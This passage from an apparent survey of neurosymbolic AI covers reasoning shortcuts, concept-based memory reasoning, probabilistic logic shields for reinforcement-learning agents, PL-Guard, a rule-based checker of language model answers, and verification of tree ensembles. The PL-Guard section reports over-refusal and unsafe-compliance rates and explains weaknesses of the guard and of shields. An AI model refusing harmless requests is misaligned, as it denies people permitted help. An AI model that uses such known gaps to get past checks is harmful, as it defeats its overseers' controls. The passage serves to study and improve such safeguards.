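Marconato and colleagues then imagine an ambulance that reuses the network with a new rule: in an emergency, it may cross a red light if there is no pedestrian. The network labels the child as a red light, so the ambulance drives on, obeying its rule, and the theorem still holds. Marra and colleagues conclude more generally that a guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their intended meaning.

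Unlike the single misreading of the washed-out traffic light, a shortcut is systematic, and it does not affect the decisions until the rules or the surroundings change. It does no harm if they never change and nobody needs the explanations.

### What accuracy on answers can guarantee

In principle, one can count the shortcuts of a task before training anything:

number of shortcuts = number of readings that give the right answer for every training combination − 1

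In the digit example, there are five kinds of image, each with five possible values, which gives 5^5 = 3,125 possible readings. Three of these fit, and subtracting the intended one leaves two shortcuts.

The number of shortcuts can get very large. If a network reads all concepts together, each group of M combinations that share an answer multiplies the number of readings that fit the training data by M^M. This holds even when the data cover every combination, so more data of the same kind would not remove any shortcuts. Three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean "stop", which gives 3^3 = 27 fitting readings, 26 of them shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of eight combinations mean "stop", and there are 823,542 shortcuts.

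Identifiability theory concerns when the data determine the concepts uniquely. Its main result is that if the count is zero, every model that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts. This assumes that an image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that a model can't gain by hedging between concepts that lead to different answers. Probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog meet the last condition. The result also assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data, which real training never quite reaches.

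When shortcuts exist, high accuracy on answers is almost no evidence that the concepts are right. Marconato and colleagues restate a 2024 theorem by Yang and colleagues that if the rules let several combinations of concepts produce the same answer, a flexible enough network can have zero loss on answers and an arbitrarily large loss on concepts. This is because a logarithmic loss has no upper limit. For example, a network that confidently swaps 2s and 3s might give the true value a probability of one in a thousand (a loss of 6.9) or one in a million (13.8), and it would still get 5 as the sum of 2 and 3.

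Wang and colleagues (2023) identified an important exception. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, and the rule gives a different answer for each concept when all the images show that concept. Then the error on concepts is at most proportional to the square root of the error on answers. Ordinary addition of two digits has no shortcuts because it meets these conditions, since 0+0, 1+1, 2+2 and so on are all different. The result doesn't cover the four combinations above, which leave out 2+2, or the coin task, where two heads and two tails both give the answer "same".

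### Looking for shortcuts

Counting the possible readings by hand is impractical for most tasks. A tool called countrss writes the conditions on a reading as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network processes each object separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too big. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the intended reading is the only one, and attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints.

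After training, the most reliable check is to label the concepts in a sample of images by hand and compare the labels with the network's output. Another measure, besides accuracy, is collapse, the share of concept values that the network no longer uses. Both wrong readings of the digits use four of the five values, so their collapse is 0.2. A network with low collapse can still have learned the wrong concepts. For example, one that swaps heads and tails has a collapse of 0 and a concept accuracy of 0%.

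An engineer without concept labels can check for shortcuts by training several models from different random starts and comparing their concepts. If the models all answer correctly but disagree about what is in the image, at least one of them has taken a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are right, because the models may all have taken the same shortcut.

### Repairing them

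The digit example shows how much depends on choosing the right addition to the training:

| Addition to the training | Is "3, 2, 3" still possible? | Is "4, 1, 2" still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A label for the digit 1 | yes | yes |
| A label for the digit 2 | no | no |
| A second task: is each digit even? | no | yes |
| A second task: the product of the digits | no | no |
| A penalty if the image can't be redrawn from its reading | no | no |

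Labelling the 1 is unnecessary because the sums already determine it. The second task about even digits does not rule out a shortcut that keeps even digits even and odd digits odd. Redrawing works here because both shortcuts merge two digits, but it would not stop a network from swapping heads and tails.

The table is also based on the assumption that labelling one image of a 2 determines how the network classifies every other image of a 2. A flexible network could fit the labelled image and misclassify the others, and in the worst case someone would have to label every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels removed all shortcuts in benchmarks with digits and geometric shapes, but not in BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images.

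Labels from a large pre-trained model are cheaper than hand-made ones. Such a model has learned what pedestrians look like from captioned pictures rather than from decisions to stop, so it is less likely to confuse them with red lights. The overview cites studies from 2025 in which these models got some basic visual concepts wrong. Newer models may well do better, which an engineer can check with a small hand-labelled sample. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses no concept labels and instead adds general knowledge about how concepts relate to each other, as a preference during training. This can make a model less likely to learn some shortcuts, but it can't separate two concepts that have the same relations in the added knowledge.

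### One labelled example per concept

The most striking repair so far needs very few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, gave DeepProbLog and similar systems a prototype for each concept. The network turns every image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype is the average of the points for the labelled images of that concept. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the higher the probability of that concept:

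P(concept c) = exp(−d_c²) / sum of exp(−d²) over all competing concepts

Here d_c is the distance to the prototype of c. When the logic produces an error, training moves the image's point mainly relative to prototypes that are already close. An image that looks like the labelled 3 is therefore hard to reclassify as a 7, even if a 7 would make the sum correct.

With prototypes and one labelled image per concept, DeepProbLog's average F1 score on concepts rose from 4% to 96% on a digit-addition task that included only some pairs of digits, and from 25% to 94% on a task about coloured shapes. Part of this improvement comes from the labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained an ordinary network on the same labelled images plus more than 150 altered copies before connecting it to the logic. It reached 55% on the digits and 91% on the shapes, so prototypes made a large difference only on the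 digits.

On the digits, two other repairs worked with DeepProbLog only when combined. Labelling every 4 and every 9 left it at 1%, as did a penalty that encourages varied concepts, but using both raised it to 96%, as high as the prototypes. With semantic loss, the same combination reached only 31%, while prototypes reached 98%, so prototypes seem to depend less on the design of the rest of the system.

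Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that labelling each concept in one image can leave as few shortcuts as labelling it in every image where it occurs. For the proof, they assume that each concept's images form their own cluster, closest to a single prototype. This is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for a concept like "the road ahead is clear".

On the BDD-OIA driving images, F1 on concepts rose only from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, even though 126 images had labels for all 21 concepts. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network distinguished more situations but still misnamed most of them. Missing labels also lowered F1 on the shapes task, from 94% to 65% when one concept had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none. The method looks ready for tasks with simple, distinct concepts, but there is no good evidence yet that it works for driving.

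### Models that report doubtful concepts

If nobody can remove a shortcut, a model can at least give low confidence to the affected concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) found in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* that ordinary neurosymbolic models instead tend to settle on one interpretation of the concepts and predict it with high confidence. Their method, BEARS, trains several concept networks to disagree about the concepts while still answering correctly, then averages their predictions.

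In the digit example, three networks might each learn one of the three readings. The average of their predictions would be certain about images of 0 and 1. For an image of a 2, it would assign a probability of one third to each of 2, 3 and 4. A user would then know which concepts to distrust and which images to label first. According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

The averaging has to preserve which readings belong together. For images of a 2 and a 3, the readings "2 and 3", "3 and 2" and "4 and 1" all give the correct sum. If a model stored only separate probabilities for each image and multiplied them, it would also allow "2 and 2" or "4 and 3", and the probability of the correct sum would drop from 1 to one third. Many fast neurosymbolic systems assume this independence, so a single model of that kind usually can't represent uncertainty about concepts without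 getting some answers wrong.

### Concept-based memory reasoning

Researchers in Leuven also work on concept-based models, which use concept labels from the start. In the basic version, the concept bottleneck model, one network predicts concepts from an image and a second component predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The concepts may leave out information the task needs, which lowers accuracy, and the second component is often a neural network that people can't interpret.

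Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, replaced the second component with a book of learned rules. Each rule marks every concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. For a new image, one network predicts the concepts, another looks at the same image and gives each rule a probability of being the one to apply, and the computer then evaluates the rules on the concepts:

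P(answer) = sum over all rules of P(rule selected) × P(rule is true)

Suppose a model decides whether a car may go, and its rule book contains the rules "green light and no pedestrian" and "no red light and no pedestrian". The concept network assigns probabilities of 0.9 to "green light", 0.05 to "red light" and 0.1 to "pedestrian", and the selector gives the first rule 0.8 and the second 0.2. The probability of "go" is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.82.

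An engineer can check such a book before anyone uses the model. Both rules require "pedestrian" to be false, so the answer can't be "go" when that concept is true, whichever rule the selector picks. Debot and colleagues likewise verified that a model for celebrity photographs never predicts wavy hair for someone it has classified as bald.

Proving that a model will give a particular answer is much harder, because every rule in its rulebook would have to be true in that situation. If the same car had learned rules for "stop", such as "red light" and "pedestrian", nobody could prove that it stops for pedestrians, because the selector might pick the red-light rule. A designer who wants that guarantee should therefore have the model learn when the car is allowed to drive on.

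These are some of the accuracies Debot and colleagues report, in per cent. The black box is a neural network without concepts, and the bottleneck model uses a neural network to get from concepts to answers:

| Task | Memory reasoning | Bottleneck model | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.3 | 97.4 | 83.3 |
| Sum of two digits, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 94.7 | 72.5 | 83.3 |
| Celebrity faces | 63.2 | 50.3 | 65.3 |
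| Restaurant reviews | 85.1 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The model comes within four points of the black box on faces and reviews, and keeps most of its accuracy when concepts are missing. Its lead on sums is less impressive, because it learned from labelled digits and the black box didn't. It also found the correct rules in every run on sums. People can add rules during training. When the book was too small to hold all the correct rules, adding some by hand led the model to fix others it had learned.

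### The selector and concept leakage

The selector is why accuracy stays so high, but it can also bypass the concepts. Debot and colleagues prove that their model can match any neural network that answers yes or no, whatever the concepts are. The proof needs only three rules: one without conditions, one that requires every concept and one that forbids every concept. The selector picks the rule without conditions to get a "yes", and whichever of the other two is false for the image to get a "no". The concepts then have no influence on the answer, and the rules do not explain it. To discourage this, training favours rules that resemble the typical examples they apply to.

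*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much such models depend on information that bypasses the concepts. It compares a model's normal predictions with those it makes when the selector has no access to the image, for example when it picks rules in their average proportions. The share of predictions that stay the same is the model's independence score. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on tasks where the concepts contained all the information needed. Debot and Marra conclude that these models, which include their own, are "not genuinely interpretable".

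To fix this, they also propose a training penalty for predictions that change when the bypass is closed. In one simple model that judged whether a face looks young, the penalty shifted most of the weight from unnamed quantities to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. On digit sums, memory reasoning at first failed to use its rules properly without the selector. After a change to how it learns rules, it was almost perfectly accurate and almost fully independent of the selector.

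The score needs a larger test set than the paper suggests. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, the paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality it cites yields a wider interval of about 56% to 64%.

Low independence weakens explanations more than proofs. If every rule for "go" requires that no pedestrians be present, the model can't output "go" when it detects one, whichever rule the selector picks. But if the rulebook contains a rule with no conditions, nothing useful can be proved.

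Concept leakage is a separate problem, in which the concept values themselves carry extra information. A network might output 0.91 for "red light" on a wet road and 0.97 on a dry one. Both mean "red" to a reader, but a later component could use the difference to detect rain, and the explanation would not mention it. The independence score can't detect this, because closing the bypass leaves the concepts in place. Debot and Marra assume that the designer has dealt with leakage.

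In their experiments, Debot and colleagues addressed leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no, which removes the decimals that could carry extra information. Information could still leak if the network mispredicted a concept on particular sets of images, but training on the concept labels penalises such errors, and they would lower concept accuracy. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, task accuracy consistently improved, whereas it would be expected to fall if the model relied heavily on leaked information. Leakage therefore seems a minor threat to this model, whose selector has access to the whole image anyway. It is a bigger concern for bottleneck models that pass unrounded probabilities to a neural network, because their interpretability depends entirely on the concepts carrying no other information.

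## Keeping a learning agent within logical safety rules

A self-driving car makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Researchers often train such systems by reinforcement learning. At every step, an agent (the program that makes the decisions) receives information about the state of its environment, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that is high when things go well. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Because the agent learns by trial and error, without safeguards it may crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing.

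A shield is a component that uses stated safety rules to block an agent's unsafe actions or make them less likely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Its shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shield must also block actions that make danger unavoidable later, such as driving so close to a cliff that the car can no longer brake in time. To find these actions, the method models driving as a game against an environment that may always make the worst possible move, and allows only actions after which the car can still stay safe.

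The resulting guarantee holds from the first training step. But it requires a model of the environment that includes every danger that could occur. The shield also needs definite facts, while camera images may only support a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead.

### A shield written in ProbLog

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, let the shield work with such probabilities. Their ProbLog program has three parts: the agent's policy, a description of the current state, and the safety rules. This is their example of a car, with plainer names and two rules for steering added to complete it:

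```
0.5::do(accelerate); 0.2::do(steer_right); 0.1::do(steer_left);
    0.1::do(brake); 0.1::do(nothing).

0.8::obstacle(front).  0.5::obstacle(right).  0.2::obstacle(left).

0.9::crash :- do(accelerate), obstacle(front).
crash :- do(steer_left), obstacle(left).
crash :- do(steer_right), obstacle(right).
safe :- not(crash).
```

One neural network supplies the probabilities of the five actions, exactly one of which the car will take. Another supplies the probabilities of obstacles. Under the programmer's rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, steering into an occupied side always causes one, and braking or doing nothing is safe.

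ProbLog calculates how likely each action is to be safe by adding up possible worlds, as it does for any query. For accelerating, the answer is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The shield then multiplies the original probability of each action by its safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ the shielded one, a an action and s the state. P_π(safe | s) is the safety of the original policy as a whole, which is the sum of the products in this table:

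| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The original policy is safe with probability 0.52. The same sum with the shielded probabilities gives about 0.68, so the car would still crash almost one time in three. Accelerating is still its most likely action.

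This shield can also block an action outright, because an action that is certain to be unsafe gets a shielded probability of zero. For that to happen, both the rules and the sensor readings must be certain, and a neural network's outputs rarely reach exactly 0 or 1.

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. The new safety equals the average of the squared safety values divided by the average safety value, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The improvement is the variance of the safety values divided by their average, which is 0.083 / 0.52 = 0.16 for the car. A shield therefore helps most when the available actions differ a lot in safety, and it changes nothing when they are all equally dangerous.

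The proposition holds for any original policy with some chance of being safe, but "safe" here means safe according to the program. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in perception, such as misreading a washed-out traffic light.

### Training through the shield

When a shield rejects unsafe actions, the agent draws actions from its policy until one passes. The learning algorithm then updates the original policy as if it had produced the accepted action without the shield. This can prevent the agent from finding the best policy, even with perfect safety information. The Leuven method can update the shielded policy directly because its ProbLog circuit provides gradients. The agent also learns about actions it didn't take, since the program computes the safety of every action.

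Shielding alone could still reinforce a risky action that happened to pay off. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss, which is the semantic loss applied to the shielded policy:

safety loss = −ln P_π⁺(safe | s)

For the car this is −ln(0.68), or 0.39, and it would be zero for a completely safe policy. A coefficient α sets its weight relative to the reward. Raising α can make the policy less safe. On the harder of two racing tracks with noisy sensors, raising it from 0.5 to 5 increased violations from 0.17 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward collapsed.

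The paper's other proposition is that training converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in all states. In that case the shield removes every unsafe action and the safety loss is zero, which leaves an ordinary policy-gradient method. For neural networks, theory generally guarantees only that such methods reach a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The assumption of perfect information also excludes the noisy sensors for which the researchers designed the shield.

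In the experiments, Yang and colleagues trained the sensors beforehand and then kept them fixed. This was sensible, because if the safety loss could also change the sensors, the easiest way to reduce it might be to make them detect fewer obstacles.

Labelled images for training sensors can be expensive. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) replaces them with feedback on whether a step broke a constraint. A network learns to describe the state so that an action's stated preconditions hold when the action caused no violation. This substantially reduced violations in four domains, but such indirect labels can lead networks to learn the wrong concepts. The method also blocks actions based on only the most likely description of the state. An obstacle with a probability of 0.4 could therefore count as absent, whereas the Leuven shield would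 still make driving towards it less likely.

### Results in three games

Yang and colleagues tested their method in three games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent must collect stars on a grid without stepping into a fire. Pacman is similar, but moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent must drive round a track without touching the grass. The researchers trained every agent for 600,000 steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

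With perfect sensors, they report 50.2% fewer violations than an unshielded agent had and 25.7% fewer than an agent with a rejecting shield. With noisy sensors, which were over 99% accurate, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. Rewards were similar or slightly higher on average. The figures for individual games, here with perfect sensors and again on a scale from 0 to 1, imply larger relative reductions of about 57% and 41%:

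| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, actions always work | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stars, actions have random effects | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Both shields eliminate violations in the simplest game, where the rules fully describe the danger. About four-fifths of the probabilistic shield's advantage over the rejecting one comes from Car Racing. The sensors there detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, so an action that looks safe may still carry the car off the track. A rejecting shield that relied entirely on these sensors did worse than no shield.

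It isn't clear how much the shield contributed to the racing results. On the smoother track with perfect sensors, training with the safety loss alone gave fewer violations than the full method (0.14 versus 0.21) and a higher reward. In the simplest version of Stars, though, the safety loss alone left violations at 0.52.

Reading a shield can also reveal gaps in its rules. The racing program has sensors for grass in front, on the left and on the right, but the published rules use only the left and right ones. Accelerating therefore counts as safe when there is grass straight ahead and none on either side. A programmer could quickly find this gap and fix it with one more rule.

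A shield that considers only the next step can let the agent walk into a trap. In Pacman, the researchers extended the program to look further ahead, which required more sensors around the agent:

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | no result |

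Looking two or three steps ahead clearly helped, but the researchers didn't train an agent with four-step lookahead. Looking further ahead also requires adding assumptions to the program, such as, in the two-step version, that the agent stands still after its first move and that ghosts can move to any neighbouring square. The shield therefore needs some knowledge of the environment that the one-step version didn't need.

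### Shielding whole behaviours

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, again including De Raedt and Marra, presents a way to look ahead with less computation. It applies the shield to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive up to the next junction". An option's safety is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways it could unfold.

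Suppose driving up to the junction takes three steps that are safe with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. The whole option is then safe with probability 0.75, although a one-step shield would begin by approving a step that is 99% safe. The agent doesn't know the later probabilities in advance, so a second component, the safety critic, learns to estimate them from experience. After each step it moves its estimate towards this target:

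target = P(safe | s, a) × [β + (1 − β) × estimate for the next state]

Here β is the probability that the option ends in the next state. If the critic has learned that the last two steps are safe with probability 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, its target for the first step is 0.99 × 0.76, or 0.75. The ProbLog program still evaluates only one step at a time, so the circuit stays small. The shield then reweights options with the same formula that the earlier shield used for actions.

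Ascari and colleagues prove that this calculation has exactly one solution if options have a maximum length. The proof covers exact updates, which require knowing the environment's transition probabilities. It doesn't show that a neural critic trained on a limited number of drives will come close to that solution.

The researchers tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city, with ten random seeds and 500,000 steps per run. On one map, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3 whatever the agent chooses, which imitates inertia. The rules count stopping as safe, but next to a pedestrian an order to stop may come too late. Option shielding had 75% fewer violations than one-step shielding when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when it had learned beforehand. It also had 79% and 99% fewer violations, respectively, than an agent with the same options and a penalty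 for breaking rules, so the options alone don't explain the improvement. The results for the pretrained critic may somewhat overstate the method's safety, since collecting the experience it learns from could also involve violations.

On a larger map, agents with one-step shielding had few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so a comparison with them is of little use. Agents with option shielding and a pretrained critic reached the goal with almost no violations.

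Ascari and colleagues designed the four options by hand and assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. The experiments show that the critic can learn long-term risk in a small city, but not how well the shield works with an error-prone camera.

### Several agents at once

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) applied the Leuven shield to groups of agents. They prove that if every agent has a shield, the group's joint policy is, in expectation, at least as safe as it was without shields, but they note that this doesn't guarantee safety at each step. "Safe" in their study means obeying whatever norm is stated, which can be one about cooperation.

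In the game Stag Hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who tries it alone receives a penalty. Hunting a hare gives a small, certain reward. Agents without a shield settled on hares and earned about 2 points per step. With a shield that forbids hares, they earned 5. Because the shield forced the agents to hunt stags, this result mainly confirms that it works as designed.

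In a grid version, where agents can also harvest plants, two unshielded agents caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode. A weak shield, which required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised this to 12.8, and a stronger one raised it to 77.3. Yet the agents with the weak and strong shields had almost identical safety scores, 0.96 and 0.95. The score measures how well agents follow their own shield's rules, so a high score gives little assurance if those rules are weak.

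A shield can also affect agents that don't have one. When five agents shared network weights, shielding two of them made the whole group cooperate more. In a game where agents contribute to a common fund, this happened even when contributing lost money for everyone, so a badly chosen rule could spread the same way.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

None of these probabilistic shields enforces a limit on total risk. An agent that is 99% safe at every step has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps unharmed. A user might want to limit the total risk, for example to a 10% chance of ever crashing, and let the agent act freely within that limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both perfectly. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an environment in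 reinforcement learning and gives the probability of each next state for every state and action.

A shield is called safe if every agent that uses it stays within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never changes an agent that already stays within the limit on its own. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero, but for any limit between 0 and 1, there is an environment with five states in which no shield has both.

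The proof can be illustrated with a drone that the wind blows east or west with equal probability. On either side, the drone can take a safe detour or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. An agent that takes the shortcut only in the east, or only in the west, crashes half the time, which is acceptable. An agent that takes both shortcuts always crashes.

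Suppose the drone is in the east and the agent chooses the shortcut. If the shield blocks this, it interferes with the acceptable agent that takes only the eastern shortcut. If it allows the shortcut, it must block the western one on other flights, or the agent that takes both would always crash. But then it interferes with the acceptable agent that takes only the western shortcut. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it only has information about the drone's current path, not about what the agent would have done on the other.

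Judging each action separately doesn't solve the problem, because individually acceptable risks add up. In another of the paper's examples, three steps that each carry a 10% risk give a total risk of 27.1%. Heck and colleagues show that shields that block only actions much riskier than the safest alternative may not guarantee any limit on the total risk.

The theorem is consistent with the Leuven result, which guarantees only that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original. The Leuven shield has neither of the two properties. In the car's single decision, the original policy has a crash risk of 0.48 and the shielded policy 0.32. The shield would change the original policy even if the limit were 0.5, which that policy already meets. If the limit were 0.3, the shielded policy would still exceed it. Option shielding reweights probabilities in the same way, so it doesn't enforce a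 limit either.

A designer who needs a firm limit has to accept some unnecessary blocking. Heck and colleagues reduce it with "saturated" shields, which stay within the limit but would break it if they allowed any further policy. In the drone story, such a shield might allow the eastern shortcut and always block the western one. They build these shields from recorded behaviour, adding one choice at a time and checking the worst case after each. In a simulated delivery task with a risk limit of 0.2, the classical shield allowed 21% of a reckless agent's choices, while a shield built from records allowed 66% and kept the risk at 0.200.

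These constructions require complete knowledge of the environment's probabilities, a requirement the Leuven shields were designed to avoid. Brorholt and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an intermediate case where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent estimates the probabilities as it explores, and the shield, which may be restrictive at first, adapts as the estimates improve.

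### Checking a language model's answers

ProbLog rules can also check what a language model writes. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built such a system in Amsterdam and Utrecht. Its rules cover two kinds of mistake: unsafe compliance, which means helping with a harmful request, and over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless one. These are two of the rules:

```
unsafe_weapon_steps :- prompt_weapons, response_steps.
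over_refusal_figurative :- prompt_figurative_language, response_refuses.
```

A language model first drafts an answer. For every condition in the rules, such as whether the answer refuses the request, the system then has a language model continue a prompt with "True" or "False". It uses the probabilities of these two words to calculate the probability of the condition:

P(condition) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

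ProbLog uses these values to compute the probability of each mistake. If any unsafe-compliance rule has a probability above 0.5, the system recommends refusing or rewriting. Otherwise, if an over-refusal rule has a probability above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer. The language model then writes the final answer with this recommendation in its prompt.

The researchers tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless and 200 harmful requests, with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model from 2024. Another language model, from the Qwen family, graded the answers:

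| Method | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Safety policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful answer out of 200, while the judge let through 12. But PL-Guard refused 36 harmless requests and the judge only 13, so the judge made fewer mistakes overall. Which is better depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than an unnecessary refusal. The comparison uses a threshold of 0.5 for PL-Guard, and a different threshold might give a better balance. Expanding the rules from four conditions to 16 lowered unsafe compliance from 2.0% to 0.5%, but expanding them to 24 brought no further improvement.

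PL-Guard's main attraction is that a person can trace its decisions. In one example, a model refused to tell a user how to blow up a balloon. PL-Guard assigned a probability of 0.867 to "the answer refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is harmless". Their product is about 0.54, just over the threshold, so PL-Guard correctly recommended answering.

In another case, a user asked how to get someone else's official record, and the model explained which office to contact. The system rated the request as harmful with probability 0.060 and the answer with 0.107, so the probability of unsafe compliance was only 0.006. According to the trace, the error lies in the language model's reading of the request, not in the rules, and adding a condition about other people's private records could fix it. Chatterji and colleagues note that the benchmark's label is debatable, because referring someone to the proper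 office is arguably safe.

These traces are only as reliable as their probabilities, which the researchers didn't calibrate against how often the conditions are true. ProbLog also treats the conditions as independent, although a harmful request makes a harmful answer more likely. If each had a probability of 0.6, ProbLog would multiply the two to get 0.36, and the system wouldn't intervene. But if they always occurred together, the correct probability would be 0.6, which is above the threshold for intervening.

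PL-Guard can't guarantee a safe answer even when its diagnosis is correct, because it passes its recommendation to the language model that wrote the first answer, and the model may follow it only in part. A classical shield, by contrast, replaces a forbidden action, so the agent can't carry it out.

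## Proving properties of tree ensembles and neural networks

Verification checks a model before anyone uses it, unlike a shield, which works while an agent is acting. The regulator in the loan example wanted proof that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) translates a tree ensemble and a question of this kind into a single logical formula. The formula describes two applicants who differ only in income, and requires the one who earns more to get the lower score. A solver then looks for values that satisfy the formula. Any values it finds describe two applicants for whom the model breaks the rule. If it proves that there are none, the rule holds for every possible applicant.

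The difficulty is that ten trees with 64 leaves (endpoints) each already allow about 10^18 combinations of leaves. The method therefore first removes branches that are irrelevant to the question. For a question about men aged 32 or older, for example, it removes any branch for people under 23. If the solver still runs out of time, the method splits the input range in two and tries each half separately. The user may also have to supply background knowledge, because the solver could otherwise return an impossible applicant, such as one who is both single and married.

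### One optimisation problem for many properties

In a second paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, replaced the general-purpose solver with a search designed for trees, called Veritas. It treats each property as a problem of the same form:

maximise T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁), subject to conditions on x₁ and x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, and T₁ and T₂ are the outputs of two ensembles, which can be the same ensemble. For a question about a single input, T₁ is simply zero. If the bank approves applicants whose score is above zero, its questions look like this:

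| Property | What to maximise | The property holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: small changes can't turn this refusal into an approval | The score of any application close to the refused one | the maximum is at most 0 |
| Monotonicity: more income never lowers the score | The lower earner's score minus the higher earner's, all else equal | the maximum is at most 0 |
| Fairness: sex makes little difference | The difference in score between two people who differ only in sex | the maximum is below an agreed limit |
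| No dominant feature | The difference in score between two people who differ only in that feature | the maximum is below an agreed limit for every feature |

Someone has to choose the limits, and define what counts as a small change. Veritas can't tell whether those choices are sensible.

### How Veritas searches

Suppose an ensemble has two trees that both look only at age. The first adds 2 to the score of anyone under 40 and subtracts 1 from everyone else's. The second adds 3 to the score of anyone aged 50 or older and subtracts 2 from everyone else's. Adding the highest value in each tree gives an upper bound of 5 on the score. This bound is correct but too high, because nobody is both under 40 and 50 or older.

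Veritas avoids such impossible combinations by treating each leaf as a box, the set of inputs that reach it. In this example a box is a range of ages, but with more features it has a range for each of them. Two leaves from different trees are compatible if their boxes overlap. Every real input reaches one leaf in each tree, so these leaves must all be compatible with one another. In a graph that connects compatible leaves, they form a clique, a group whose members are all connected to each other. Any clique with one leaf from each tree also corresponds to a possible input, because boxes that overlap in pairs always have at least one point in common. Finding the highest score therefore means finding the clique of this kind with the highest total.

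The search builds cliques one tree at a time and gives each partial clique s a value:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

The first part, g, adds up the leaves chosen so far. The second part, h, is an estimate for the remaining trees. For each of them it takes the highest leaf that is still compatible with all the chosen ones. This estimate is admissible, meaning that it may be too high but never too low. Veritas always extends the partial clique with the highest f:

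| Leaves chosen | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Under 40 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 40 or over | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 40 or over, 50 or over | 2 | 0 | 2 |
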